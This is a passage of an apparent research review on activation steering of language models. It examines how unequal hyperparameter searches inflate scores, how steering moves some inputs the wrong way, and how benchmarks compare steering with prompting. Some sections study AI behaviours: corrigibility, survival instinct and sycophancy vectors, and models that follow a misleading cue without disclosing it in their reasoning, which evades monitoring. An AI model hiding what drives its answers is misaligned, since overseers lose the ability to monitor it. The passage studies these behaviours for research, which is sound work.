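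Turner and colleagues also suggest that steering may bring out abilities that no prompt can reach. A model might be able to write both eloquently and mathematically, yet never do both at once because its training text rarely combined them. This possibility is a good reason to study steering even where prompts score higher on ordinary tasks. But the evidence they cite is their own comparisons with prompting, including the one that used the borrowed prompt that made OPT more toxic.

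The best case for these early comparisons is that equal, small amounts of data are sometimes the realistic condition. Greenblatt gave an example himself: a developer catches an AI system doing something very harmful, has only a few recorded cases, and must correct the system before using it again. Li and colleagues designed their main comparison in this spirit. A few-shot prompt can hold only so many examples, so they limited ITI and fine-tuning to 5% of the questions as well, about 41. (Their appendix gives 10% for the few-shot prompt, perhaps counting the further 5% that they set aside for validation.)

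A test with little training data is fair as long as its conclusion is limited to small data budgets. Li and colleagues found that the benefit of ITI levelled off early as they added training questions, so ITI performs near its best on a small budget, while fine-tuning might keep improving with more data. Even with so few examples, the few-shot prompt scored higher than ITI.

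## How an unequal search inflates a score

The founding papers compared many layers and coefficients for steering but tried only a few prompts and usually one set of fine-tuning settings. This unequal search can favour steering in two ways. First, a team that tries more settings is more likely to find a good one. Second, every score depends partly on luck, so the highest of many scores tends to be a lucky one. The first gain is real, although it may come from the size of the search rather than the method. The second disappears when someone tests the chosen setting on new examples.

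### The best of many noisy scores

Suppose that researchers score each setting on 40 test prompts, and that every setting has a true success rate of 0.50, meaning that it would succeed on half of a very large set of prompts. Scores based on only 40 prompts scatter around 0.50 with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.079

A single prompt, chosen in advance, has an expected score of 0.50. If the researchers instead try n settings with independent scores and report the highest, its expected value is about

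0.50 + 0.079 × mₙ

where mₙ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard bell curve. This is about 1.54 for 10 draws and 2.51 for 100. The best of 10 prompts therefore scores about 0.62, and the best of 100 steering settings (20 layers with five coefficients each, for example) scores about 0.70. Steering appears to beat the searched prompt by eight points and the single prompt by 20, although none of the settings has any effect on the success rate.

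The calculation assumes that one setting's luck is unrelated to another's, but neighbouring layers and coefficients often produce nearly the same answers to the same 40 prompts. If the 100 settings fall into ten groups, and all the settings in a group give identical answers, there are only ten independent chances to score well by luck, and the expected best score drops to 0.62. If instead every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Luck that all the settings share moves every score up or down together, so picking the highest score gains nothing from it. With ρ = 0.75, the inflation is halved, and the expected best of the 100 scores is about 0.60.

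In practice, settings also differ in quality. Suppose the true success rates of both steering settings and prompts vary around 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.079, the same as that of the noise. Neither method is better, because each has the same mix of good and bad settings. On average, half of the winner's lead over 0.50 is then real and half is luck. The table gives approximate expected scores in both cases, first on the prompts the researchers used to pick the winner and then on new prompts.

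| Search | All settings equally good: same prompts | All settings equally good: new prompts | Settings differ: same prompts | Settings differ: new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One setting | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Best of 10 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Best of 100 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.78 | 0.64 |

Testing on new prompts removes the luck, so the score of the best of 100 settings falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in the first case and from 0.78 to 0.64 in the second, where it still leads the best of 10 by five points and the single setting by 14. A held-out set, such as the separate instructions that AxBench keeps for its final scores, therefore removes the luck but not the advantage of a larger search. The remaining 14-point lead may matter to a developer who can run 100 steering settings overnight but has time to write only one prompt, but it is not evidence that steering is the better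 method.

A difference in the number of attempts matters most when one side has very few. Going from one attempt to 10 adds 1.54 standard errors to the expected best score, going from 10 to 100 adds about one more, and going from 400 to 560 adds only about 0.1. A larger test set reduces the inflation. With 400 prompts instead of 40, the best of 100 useless settings would score about 0.56.

### How papers from 2026 divide the search

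Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues ran one of the wider searches in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026). They gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama model system prompts that told it to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to restore honesty and compassion by steering. They tested three methods at each of the model's 80 layers. The first method added a vector at a fixed strength, and they tried five coefficients for it, making 400 settings. The other two changed only the tokens whose activations fell on the wrong side of a threshold, and they tried seven coefficients for each, making 560 settings per method. They also compared steering every token with steering only the response, which doubles these totals.

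For each method, the researchers chose the setting with the highest honesty or compassion score among those that kept at least 90% of the normal model's coherence. They appear to have chosen settings on the same prompts they used to report the results, because the paper describes 50 training examples for each behaviour and 112 test prompts for honesty and 40 for compassion, but no validation set. The scores for the chosen settings are therefore probably somewhat too high.

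This bias is too small to explain their main result. The fixed-strength method raised honesty from 24 to 75 on a 100-point scale, with a reported uncertainty of 2.9 points. If that figure is a standard error, chance would raise the best score among 400 independent settings by about nine points, far less than the observed gain of 51. The ranking of the methods is less certain, because the best threshold method scored 77 and chance could easily produce a two-point lead.

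The same search shows how much a real improvement can depend on one choice. With the same layer and coefficient, the fixed-strength method scored 75 for honesty when it steered every token, but 38 when it steered only the response. A team that tried only the second option would have badly underestimated the method.

On the test scenarios, Herbster and colleagues also measured how similar the steered answers were to the normal model's, and had the LLM judge compare answers in pairs. Both checks supported the chosen settings, but they mainly guard against errors in the judge's scores, not against the chance that the settings happened to suit those prompts. The results on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, are more convincing because the team reused the chosen settings on new examples. Honesty rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending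 on the method.

Herbster and colleagues suggest that steering did worse in AxBench largely because of the data used to build the vectors and the choice of layer. A careful layer search may well have helped steering. But their baselines were the model with a good system prompt and the model with a malicious one. They did not search for a defensive instruction to counter the malicious prompt, so their results don't show whether the same effort would have helped prompting as much.

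In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose coefficients on calibration data kept separate from all the test data. They compared four ways of building a vector: CAA, ITI and two methods based on the directions in which activations vary most. They tried nine coefficients from −2 to 2 for CAA, and 14 from −2 to 24 for each of the others. These unequal grids are sensible because the vectors need different strengths. On three of the four models for which they list the chosen values, CAA did best at 1 and the other methods at 20. Using the CAA grid for every method would have excluded the best coefficient for the other three methods on those models.

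A grid with more values can still search the most useful range less thoroughly. On Gemma-7B, the other three methods did best at 2, and the nearest values tried for them were 0 and 4. CAA's grid included four positive values up to 2. A finer search in this range might have improved the other methods' results on this model.

Ding and colleagues also used the same layer for all four methods on each model, and one coefficient for all eight behaviours, which can badly hurt a method on a particular behaviour. On the hallucination test, the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model had an accuracy of 0.58 without steering and 0.28 with one of the variation-based methods. The grid for this method included a coefficient of zero, which leaves the model unchanged, so tuning it for hallucination alone should have given a score close to 0.58 or better. The restriction suits a benchmark about deployment,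 but the 0.28 understates how well this method can do on the task.

*AmbiSteer* gives steering a larger search than prompting, yet steering alone still generally does worse. When a question about an image is ambiguous, the model is supposed to ask for clarification or list several answers. The researchers tuned steering on 300 development examples per dataset and tested it on separate data, while prompting had one instruction per dataset. On one dataset, the Qwen model asked for clarification in 3% of ambiguous cases with steering alone, compared with 44% with the prompt. Because steering had the larger search, these results are stronger evidence for prompting than they would be if the searches had been equal.

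Using both together raised the figure to 92%, but the search did not penalise settings for seeking clarification of clear questions. The development sets contained only ambiguous questions, and the researchers chose the positive coefficients that produced the most clarifications or lists. On balanced test sets, the combination produced the desired behaviour for 86.4% of ambiguous inputs on average, but also the unwanted behaviour for 66.3% of clear ones. When the researchers counted both kinds of error, the combination was less accurate than the prompt alone in four of six comparisons. They then added a classifier to select when to encourage clarification and when to discourage it, and this version beat the prompt in all six.

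### Identical settings are not equal tuning

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* shows how shared training settings can put one method at a disadvantage. Its method, CLAS, learns to calculate a steering strength for each token and layer instead of using one fixed coefficient. The paper compares CLAS with LoRA, ReFT and ordinary steering on 11 tasks, using ten training prompts, ten validation prompts and 50 test prompts per task. Because the test prompts were separate, choosing settings that did well by chance did not inflate the scores.

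CLAS, LoRA and ReFT were all trained with a learning rate of 0.003, ten examples per update and up to eight passes through the data. When there are only ten training examples, each pass produces a single update, so LoRA received at most eight. The training algorithm, AdamW, changes each trained number by roughly the learning rate at each update, so eight updates can move it by only about 0.024.

CLAS has a coefficient bias, which sets a constant steering strength before any adjustment for context. For ordinary steering, the researchers searched coefficients up to 4 on Qwen and up to 1 on the Llama models. At a learning rate of 0.003, the bias would stay close to zero. The researchers gave the bias a separate learning rate of 0.5 on Qwen and 0.1 on Llama, which lets it move by about 4 and 0.8 in eight updates. LoRA and ReFT had no comparable adjustment for each model family. Their learning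 rate may have been good, but the main experiment includes no search that could show whether it was.

CLAS also used more data than LoRA and ReFT, which learned only from the ten example answers. Its steering vectors came from up to 200 additional labelled prompts per task, after a search over as many as 120 combinations of settings at each layer. The researchers point out that a label costs much less than a written answer, which is a good practical argument for CLAS. But the comparison still measures the extra data and search along with the method.

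CLAS averaged 86.3 over ten tasks on Qwen, and LoRA averaged 78.8. These averages exclude a jailbreaking task on which LoRA and ReFT failed almost completely. On one task, which required needlessly complicated vocabulary, CLAS scored 89 and LoRA 32, which accounts for 5.7 of the 7.5 points between their averages. Repeating the training with four random seeds changed LoRA's averages by only about a point, so random variation in training can't explain the difference. LoRA's score of 32 could be due to an unsuitable learning rate or to a real weakness of LoRA when it has only ten examples.

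In an appendix, the researchers also tested LoRA at higher ranks, and it did better at rank 4 on three of the four models. CLAS's average lead over LoRA across the four models was 3.6 points at rank 1, 1.6 at rank 4 and 3.6 at rank 8. The researchers also lowered the learning rate to 0.001 for the higher ranks, so the results don't show which change mattered. Picking rank 4 after seeing these test scores would also introduce the selection bias described above, though the effect would be small with only three options.

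The results with more training data are more revealing. The table shows average scores over all 11 tasks, with CLAS first and LoRA second.

| Model | 10 examples | 100 examples | 450 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.5 / 71.7 | 88.6 / 87.7 | 89.5 / 86.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.0 / 71.0 | 90.8 / 89.6 | 90.1 / 87.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.6 / 75.5 | 82.7 / 87.2 | 86.4 / 82.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 58.9 / 56.8 | 68.5 / 75.5 | 69.6 / 68.7 |

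With 100 examples, LoRA nearly matched CLAS on two models and beat it on the other two. This supports the researchers' claim that CLAS is most useful when examples are scarce. But the extra examples also gave LoRA up to 80 updates instead of eight, so some of its improvement may have come from longer training. With 450 examples, LoRA's score then fell on all four models. More data of the same kind should not normally make a well-tuned method worse, so the shared settings probably didn't suit the larger dataset. A separate learning-rate search for each amount of data would test this.

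This study tested prompting with one fixed instruction per task and no search. On Qwen, prompting averaged 86.8 over the same ten tasks, slightly above the 86.3 for CLAS. On the smallest Llama model, it averaged 55.9, compared with 58.3 for CLAS.

The re-test by Lee and colleagues is still the clearest evidence of how much a learning-rate search can change results. In it, properly tuned LoRA variants barely differed from plain LoRA. A steering method's lead over LoRA might shrink less, because steering differs from LoRA more than these variants do. But a lead of several points over LoRA at one fixed learning rate is weak evidence that the steering method is better.

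Unequal searches also exaggerated progress in metric learning, where researchers train networks to place similar images close together. Papers claimed to have more than doubled the accuracy of decade-old methods. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Musgrave, Belongie and Lim retested old and new methods with the same network and a separate settings search for each, and found that the real progress was small. They also found that most papers had no validation set and reported the best test accuracy reached during training, which made progress look larger still.

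### A cheaper way to choose layers

A full search over layers takes a lot of computation, which is one reason researchers take shortcuts. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested a way to choose promising layers before generating any steered text. They used d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), which measures how cleanly a layer separates examples with a behaviour from those without it. Earlier researchers had introduced d′ to predict which datasets would produce effective steering vectors.

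To calculate d′, the researchers draw a line through the average activations of the two groups and find each example's position along it. They rescale the line so that the average without the behaviour is at −1 and the average with it is at +1. Then

d′ = (distance between the two averages) / (typical spread within a group)

The typical spread is the square root of the average of the two groups' variances. After rescaling, the averages are always 2 apart, so d′ is 2 divided by the spread. In the toy example from the first section, the two cheerful sentences are at 0.2 and 1.8, and the two flat ones at −0.4 and −1.6. The spread is about 0.71, so d′ is about 2.8. If the examples were closer to their group averages, d′ would be higher. Researchers can calculate d′ from the activations they already collected to build the vector, so it takes almost no extra work.

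Hundia and colleagues tested five behaviours from the CAA paper on three models with eight or nine billion parameters. Their full search tried five coefficients at each of 22 layers, for a total of 110 runs. They compared this with trying the same five coefficients at only the layer with the highest d′ (five runs) or the three layers with the highest d′ (15 runs). They computed d′ on training examples, chose the final setting on validation examples and reported its score on separate test examples.

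The table shows how much of the full search's improvement over the unsteered model each shorter search recovered. The figures are medians across the combinations of model and behaviour.

| How they built the vector | Highest layer, 5 runs | Three highest layers, 15 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, from the answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Open-ended, averaged over the whole response | 89% | 100% |
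| Open-ended, from the last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Open-ended, from the last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

With three layers, the median results were close to those of the full search and took about a seventh of the computation. But some individual results were much worse. In the multiple-choice tests, hallucination was the hardest behaviour. On Gemma, the full search raised its score from 0.32 to 0.96, while the three-layer search raised it only to 0.76. In open-ended answers, with the vector taken just before the response, the Llama model's hallucination score rose from 0.28 to 0.97 with the full search but only to 0.60 with three layers. Vectors from the last token of the response were the least reliable. On Qwen, three layers recovered less than half of the possible gain for corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy.

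The individual scores are imprecise because the test sets were small, with 50 questions per behaviour in the multiple-choice tests and 32 in the open-ended ones. The medians are more trustworthy because the pattern is consistent across 15 combinations of model and behaviour. The method still involves a coefficient search, and the study covers only difference-in-means vectors.

Results from Herbster and colleagues, who used a very similar measure of separation on their 70-billion-parameter model, also call for caution. For honesty, separation was highest near layer 32 and stayed high in later layers, but steering worked best at layer 26 and had little effect in the last layers. Clean separation shows that a layer contains information about a behaviour, but changing the activations there may come too late to influence the answer.

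Hundia and colleagues also tested whether an answer's position on the line shows if steering worked on it. In the multiple-choice tests, position was a highly accurate indicator for three behaviours but close to chance for survival instinct and sycophancy. In open-ended answers, it was inconsistent across behaviours and models.

The shorter search makes a fair comparison with prompting more practical, because it requires trying only 15 prompts instead of 110. In studies that have no held-out set, it also reduces how much luck can inflate the best score. If every setting has a true success rate of 0.50 and is scored on 50 questions, the best of 110 independent scores would average about 0.68, the best of 15 about 0.62 and the best of five about 0.58.

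## Re-tests that show the spread behind the averages

Even after a fair search, a paper usually reports one average per behaviour, and very different results can have the same average. Suppose one steering vector raises the score by 10 points on every input, while another raises it by 30 points on 60% of inputs and lowers it by 20 on the other 40%. Both average +10, because 0.6 × 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 10. A developer who wants a model to refuse dangerous requests could use the first vector, but the second would make refusal less likely for 40% of those requests.

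Ordinary error bars would not show that the second vector made 40% of inputs worse. Its effects have a standard deviation of about 24 points, but the standard error of the average over 500 test inputs is only about 1.1, so a paper could correctly report a gain of 10 ± 1.1 without mentioning the inputs that got worse. Since 2024, several teams have re-tested well-known steering methods and published the spread as well as the average.

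### Inputs that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues re-tested CAA, the difference-in-means method that Panickssery and colleagues had tried on seven behaviours. They used 40 multiple-choice datasets on topics such as political and religious views, personality traits and attitudes to AI risk. For each dataset, they built the vector from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining 50%. Their main models were Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B.

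Their measure starts from logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For each question they calculated

m = logit(target answer) − logit(other answer)

at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line through the results. The slope of that line is the steerability. An input with a negative slope is anti-steerable, meaning that the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

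Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and on several datasets almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable, meaning that steering moved them the wrong way. Steering worked well for willingness to accept a neutral change of goals, where most inputs had similarly high steerability. For myopia, a preference for small immediate rewards over larger later ones, the inputs fell into two clusters. On some datasets, steering moved one cluster the wrong way. Steering barely affected other behaviours.

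An input can count as anti-steerable even when steering does little harm. If m falls from 2.0 to 1.8, for example, the probability of the target answer only drops from 88% to 86%. But it is still a bad sign if close to half of the inputs are anti-steerable, because a direction unrelated to the behaviour would also push about half of them the wrong way.

Part of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues shuffled the answers so that "A" was the target as often as "B", and "Yes" as often as "No". Even so, the vector for accepting neutral goals worked better when the target was "B", and a vector for self-awareness worked better when it was "A". Shuffling the letters, as Wehner and colleagues recommend, evidently doesn't make the model equally easy to steer towards both. These biases explained much of the variation on some datasets, but on others most of it remained unexplained.

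Tan and colleagues repeated the search over layers on the worst datasets to see whether the failing behaviours needed a different layer, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of these datasets. They also changed the system prompt or the user's message after building the vector. Vectors that worked with the original prompt usually kept working, though on average less well. The rank correlation between steerability before and after the change was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

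Another possible defence is that the examples used to build the vectors were poor. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this with the Llama model on 36 datasets of the same kind. They used seven types of prompt to build the vectors, which differed in whether they included an instruction, five worked examples, or the answer. They built each vector from 250 training examples and tested it on 500 others with a coefficient of 1.

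All seven types had a positive average effect, and none clearly beat the rest. About a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50% across datasets. A longer account in a master's thesis, Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, separates the results by prompt type and by how well each dataset responded:

| Datasets | Average change in m | Anti-steerable inputs |
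|---|---|---|
| Six most steerable | 2.12 to 3.15 | 9.5% to 22.5% |
| All 36 | Positive for every prompt type | 29% to 43% |
| Six least steerable | Negative for some prompt types | About half |

Steering had large effects on the best six. A rise of 2.12 in m takes the probability of the target answer from 50% to 89%. On the worst six, steering was useless or slightly harmful on average.

Vectors built from different prompt types often pointed in quite different directions but tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Their results differed more on individual inputs. An input that one vector pushed the wrong way could respond normally to another, so trying a second prompt type may improve steering on particular inputs even though it doesn't make the behaviour steerable overall. Braun notes that every test used the original question format, which may have favoured vectors built from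 that format.

### From multiple choice to open-ended answers

These tests all asked a model to choose between two answers. Most users want it to write text, and Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argued that a good evaluation should meet four criteria:

- It should use open-ended prompts like those the model will meet in practice.
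- It should measure how likely the model finds different answers, as well as reading the answer it happens to give.
- It should use a scale that allows comparison between behaviours.
- It should compare the results with an informative baseline.

They illustrate the first criterion with corrigibility. Under CAA, the Llama 2 model chose "Yes, I authorize this change" in a multiple-choice question about switching to a more formal tone. Without the answer options, it replied that it could not change its tone without proper authorization. This shows only that success in one format does not guarantee success in the other, since it is a single example and Panickssery and colleagues had found effects in open-ended answers rated by GPT-4.

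The second criterion can work in steering's favour by revealing a real effect that a single written answer would miss. When the team steered the model towards myopia, it still wrote that it preferred to wait a year for a better car. But it had given "immediate" the same probability, 0.39, as the word that led to this answer, and most of its top ten next words were myopic.

To apply the criteria, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write two continuations for each prompt in sets of 50 open-ended prompts, one showing the target behaviour and one showing the opposite. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of each. The table gives the results for the quarter of continuations on which the unsteered model favoured the target least. The figures are changes in log-likelihood after rescaling, and the last column is the first figure minus the second.

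| Method and target | Target continuations | Opposite continuations | Change in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITI, truthfulness | +0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| CAA, less hallucination | +0.03 | −0.04 | +0.07 |
| CAA, corrigibility | −0.01 | −0.04 | +0.03 |
| CAA, myopia | −0.02 | −0.05 | +0.03 |
| CAA, more hallucination | +0.01 | −0.02 | +0.03 |

ITI for truthfulness worked best, since it made true continuations more likely and false ones less likely. The vector against hallucination worked mainly by making false continuations less likely. The myopia vector shifted the balance between myopic and non-myopic continuations, but it made both less likely. The gain for corrigibility disappeared when the test included three quarters of the continuations instead of one quarter.

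Pres and colleagues also report that a sycophancy vector had virtually no effect. They measured this on true and false statements, so the result means that the vector barely affected truthfulness, but it leaves open whether the model became more sycophantic.

They conclude that steering is less effective than earlier papers reported. That is plausible, but the effect sizes are hard to compare because the earlier papers measured answer probabilities and judges' ratings on different scales. The table also has no error bars, and 50 prompts per behaviour is a small sample. On the fourth criterion, they compared steering only with the unsteered model, not with a prompt.

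### How the layer and dataset change the conclusion

Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, added a misleading cue to each question, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and checked whether the model mentioned the cue in the reasoning it wrote before answering. A model that follows such a cue without mentioning it is harder to monitor. The researchers then used steering to try to make the model mention the cue more often.

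The results for their largest model, Gemma-3 with 12 billion parameters, depended heavily on the cue and on the set of test questions (GPQA, BBH or MMLU). The last three columns give percentages of all answers, and small mismatches are due to rounding.

| Questions | Cue | Layer | Started mentioning it | Stopped mentioning it | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Professor's opinion | 15 | 22 | 16 | +6 |
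| GPQA | Hidden metadata | 12 | 19 | 15 | +4 |
| GPQA | Hint about the grader | 7 | 15 | 15 | +1 |
| GPQA | Unethical insider tip | 41 | 28 | 9 | +18 |
| BBH | Professor's opinion | 3 | 13 | 3 | +10 |
| MMLU | Professor's opinion | 10 | 29 | 3 | +26 |

A paper that tested only MMLU would accurately report a gain of 26 points there. A paper that tested only the grader hint on GPQA would just as accurately report that steering had failed there. So would a paper that used only the four-billion-parameter Gemma, where the effect was close to zero on every set of questions.

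The choice of measure matters as much. When the cue was the professor's opinion on GPQA, 45% of answers did not mention it before steering. Steering made 22% of all answers start mentioning it, nearly half of that group. A team that reported only this figure would seem to have solved much of the problem. But steering also stopped 16% of all answers from mentioning the cue, and the net gain of six points has a 90% confidence interval that includes zero. Nguyen and colleagues report gains and losses side by side for this reason, and point out that strong but badly aimed steering could produce many changes in both directions.

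Their method for picking layers makes the table harder to interpret. At every layer they trained a simple classifier to predict from the activations whether the reasoning would mention the cue, and they steered at the layer where the classifier did best on the test questions. Because they did not pick layers by how well steering worked, the procedure probably did little to inflate the gains. But classifier performance was a poor guide to how well steering would work. Among the four GPQA cues, the grader hint had the best classifier and the smallest steering effect. They also steered each vector only at its own layer, so, as they acknowledge, they cannot tell whether MMLU did better than GPQA because of the questions or because layer 10 is better than layer 15.

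Layer 15 appears again in *TopoSteer* (2026), which steered an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with difference-in-means. Steering at early layers had almost no effect, steering at layer 15 improved performance, and steering at some other layers made the model perform worse than it did without steering. Depending on the layer it chose, a team could conclude that the same vector helps, hurts or does almost nothing.

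Choosing the best layer does not remove the variation between models, either. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) uses a different kind of vector, restricted to directions of low curvature, and reports the share of anti-steerable inputs at the best layer for each model and task. For sentiment, the share was 0% on a Qwen model, 50% on a Llama model and 47% on a Mistral model. For refusal, it was 71% on Qwen, 31% on Llama and 25% on Mistral. Testing only sentiment on Qwen would have missed the anti-steerable inputs found in the other five cases.

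Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because datasets that were easy to steer on Llama tended to be easy on Qwen too (rank correlation 0.77). That may hold for CAA on multiple-choice questions, but it does not seem to hold for steering in general. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman et al., 2025) re-tested three other methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, whereas the original studies had each used a handful of models. The methods were DoLa, which compares the predictions of different layers, and function vectors and task vectors, which carry a task from worked examples into a new prompt. Many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

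### Do common failures prove selective reporting?

These re-tests make a literature of almost unbroken success look suspicious, but they do not show that any particular author hid a failure. Suppose the six least steerable of the 36 datasets in Braun count as failures. A team that picks five of the 36 at random, tests them and reports every result has a 38% chance of finding no failures, and a team that picks ten has a 12% chance. A single paper with five successes is therefore unremarkable. But if ten teams each picked five datasets in this way, the chance that none of them would find a failure is only about 6 in 100,000.

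So the evidence against the literature as a whole is much stronger than the evidence against any one paper. Even across the literature, hidden results are only one possible explanation for a run of successes. As Wehner and colleagues note, later teams followed influential early papers in choosing concepts, and that can produce such a run without anyone suppressing a result.

Failing to measure the spread is different from hiding it. Tan and colleagues say that earlier papers did not study the variation between inputs, and that the missing error bars may have led to over-optimistic claims. Researchers who calculated only an average had no results on anti-steerable inputs to leave out. The original CAA paper also published some unfavorable results. Braun points out that one of its tables reports small average effects and low reliability for several datasets, which readers who remember only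 the headline results may have missed.

*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discloses that it selected layers by their results, which lets readers take the selection into account. It studies cases where a model seems to recover from steering partway through an answer. For one Gemma model, the researchers ran every experiment at two layers and kept the layer where recovery was more common. For a Llama model, they chose a layer that gave clearer results than the one on which their SAE had been trained. They acknowledge that picking a layer for its favourable outcome could introduce bias, though they made the Llama choice before the main experiments. Readers should therefore discount the reported recovery rates for these models.

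A critic would need evidence of the missing runs to prove concealment, such as logs or code for behaviours that a paper never mentions. None of these re-tests looked for such evidence, but they do justify a lower starting estimate of how well steering will work on any new behaviour. For CAA on the Llama 2 model, a reasonable estimate is that roughly a third of inputs will move the wrong way, unless a paper gives evidence that its behaviour is one of the better ones.

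### Can the training activations predict failure?

Defenders of steering reply that failure is often predictable. If researchers can identify the bad cases before steering, the wide spread in results is a reason to check each behaviour first.

Braun and colleagues found two warning signs in the activations used to build a steering vector. One is weak separation along the difference-in-means line, which they measured with d′, the statistic that Hundia and colleagues later used to choose layers. The other is inconsistent direction. Each pair of training examples gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Two differences of (4, 0) average to (4, 0), but (4, 0) and (−4, 0) average to (0, 0), so no single vector can represent what both pairs have in common.

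Braun measures how much the differences cancel when they are averaged into a steering vector. If all the differences pointed the same way, their average length would equal the length of the vector. Their average length was about twice that of the vector for the most steerable datasets and more than four times for the least steerable. Datasets whose differences agreed more in direction had larger steering effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs.

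Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested the idea much more widely, on 38 datasets and six Qwen, Gemma and Llama models with between 3 and 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = |v|² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here |v| is the length of the steering vector, and V₊ and V₋ are the total variances of the activations with and without the behaviour. In the first section's example of cheerful and flat sentences, |v|² is 10 and the variances are 2 and 1, so the ratio is about 3.3. Unlike d′, the ratio includes the spread in every direction, even those unrelated to the vector.

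They built the vectors and calculated the ratio on half of each dataset, and measured steerability on the other half. The correlation between the ratio and steerability was 0.76 across all combinations of model, dataset and layer, so the ratio accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 within single models. It was still 0.74 after they controlled for differences between datasets, and also after they controlled for differences between layers.

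They also built artificial activations with a known direction for the behaviour. The ratio tended to be higher when difference-in-means recovered that direction more accurately (rank correlation 0.91). This suggests why the ratio predicts steering, since a vector that points the wrong way is unlikely to have the intended effect.

Part of the correlation with steerability may come from vector length. Steerability measures the change in m per unit of the coefficient. Without rescaling, a longer vector moves the activations further at the same coefficient, and it also has a higher signal-to-noise ratio. A larger coefficient might therefore fix some of the apparent failures. But length cannot explain everything, because Braun and colleagues found that their measures also predicted the share of anti-steerable inputs. Lengthening a vector doesn't change its direction, so it should have little effect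 on that share.

The main evidence against predictability comes from *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which found essentially no relationship between vector separation and steering performance across 50 behaviours (R² = 0.002, p = 0.756). This contradicts Bhattarai and Alhanai's result less than it seems to, because the two studies used different measures. The 50-behaviour study used the raw size of the separation and scored how strongly a trait appeared in written answers. Bhattarai and Alhanai used the ratio of separation to noise and measured the shift between two fixed answers. Nobody has yet shown which of these differences matters. If it is the answer format, the ratio would predict steering well on multiple-choice benchmarks but poorly in most practical uses.

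Bhattarai and Alhanai acknowledge that they tested only CAA and only multiple-choice questions, and that a correlation does not prove that better separation causes better steering. Nguyen and colleagues applied vectors built on one set of questions to another set. The effect had a correlation of 0.97 with how well steering normally worked on the second set, but only 0.22 with how well it worked on the first. Some of the 0.97 came from using the same test questions for both measurements. The correlation fell to 0.75 when the team used separate halves, though these were also noisier. If this pattern holds beyond their task, a check on the training activations can miss failures that depend on where a developer later uses the vector.

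A developer also cannot use a dataset-level score to identify the inputs on which steering will fail. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses a model's internal activations to try to predict, before the model has finished its answer, whether a single steering attempt will succeed. For now, the signal-to-noise ratio is most useful as a quick first screen. A team could calculate it for 50 candidate behaviours and test only the ten with the highest values. Ten successes would be good evidence that the screen works, provided the team also reports how many behaviours it rejected.

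## Results when strong baselines enter the same test

Most of these re-tests compared steering only with the unmodified model, so they show how unreliable a vector can be but not whether a prompt is any more reliable. To find out which works better, researchers need to test every method on the same concepts with the same judge, and include a competent prompt and a competent fine-tuned model. Wu and colleagues built AxBench to do this in early 2025, and a broader benchmark, SteerScope, followed in October 2026.

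### How AxBench scores a method

The task in AxBench is to bring a given concept into answers to ordinary requests. If the concept is "terms related to apple trees" and the user asks for help with a cover letter, a good answer mentions apple trees and still helps with the letter. The concepts come from the labels of SAE features in the two- and nine-billion-parameter Gemma-2 models. Wu and colleagues drew 500 concepts for each of four layers: 10 and 20 in the smaller model, and 20 and 31 in the larger one.

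Each concept has 144 training examples. GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 answers that include the concept, and the Gemma model wrote 72 ordinary answers. Prompting uses none of these examples, because the model that writes the prompt sees only the description of the concept.

For the test, Wu and colleagues sampled ten new requests per concept and ran each steering vector at 14 coefficients. They chose the best coefficient on five of the requests and reported its score on the other five. An LLM judge rated every answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept, whether it relates to the request, and whether it is fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

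overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

One of the prompted answers printed in the paper received ratings of 1, 2 and 2. Its overall score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5, below the ordinary average of 1.67. If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. An answer that is fluent and mentions apple trees throughout but ignores the request for a cover letter scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. This rule stops a method from winning by promoting the concept so strongly that the model no longer follows the request.

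Five participants each rated 30 steered answers. The judge's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.58, about the same as the 0.57 correlation among the participants themselves.

### Prompting came first, mostly because of the larger model

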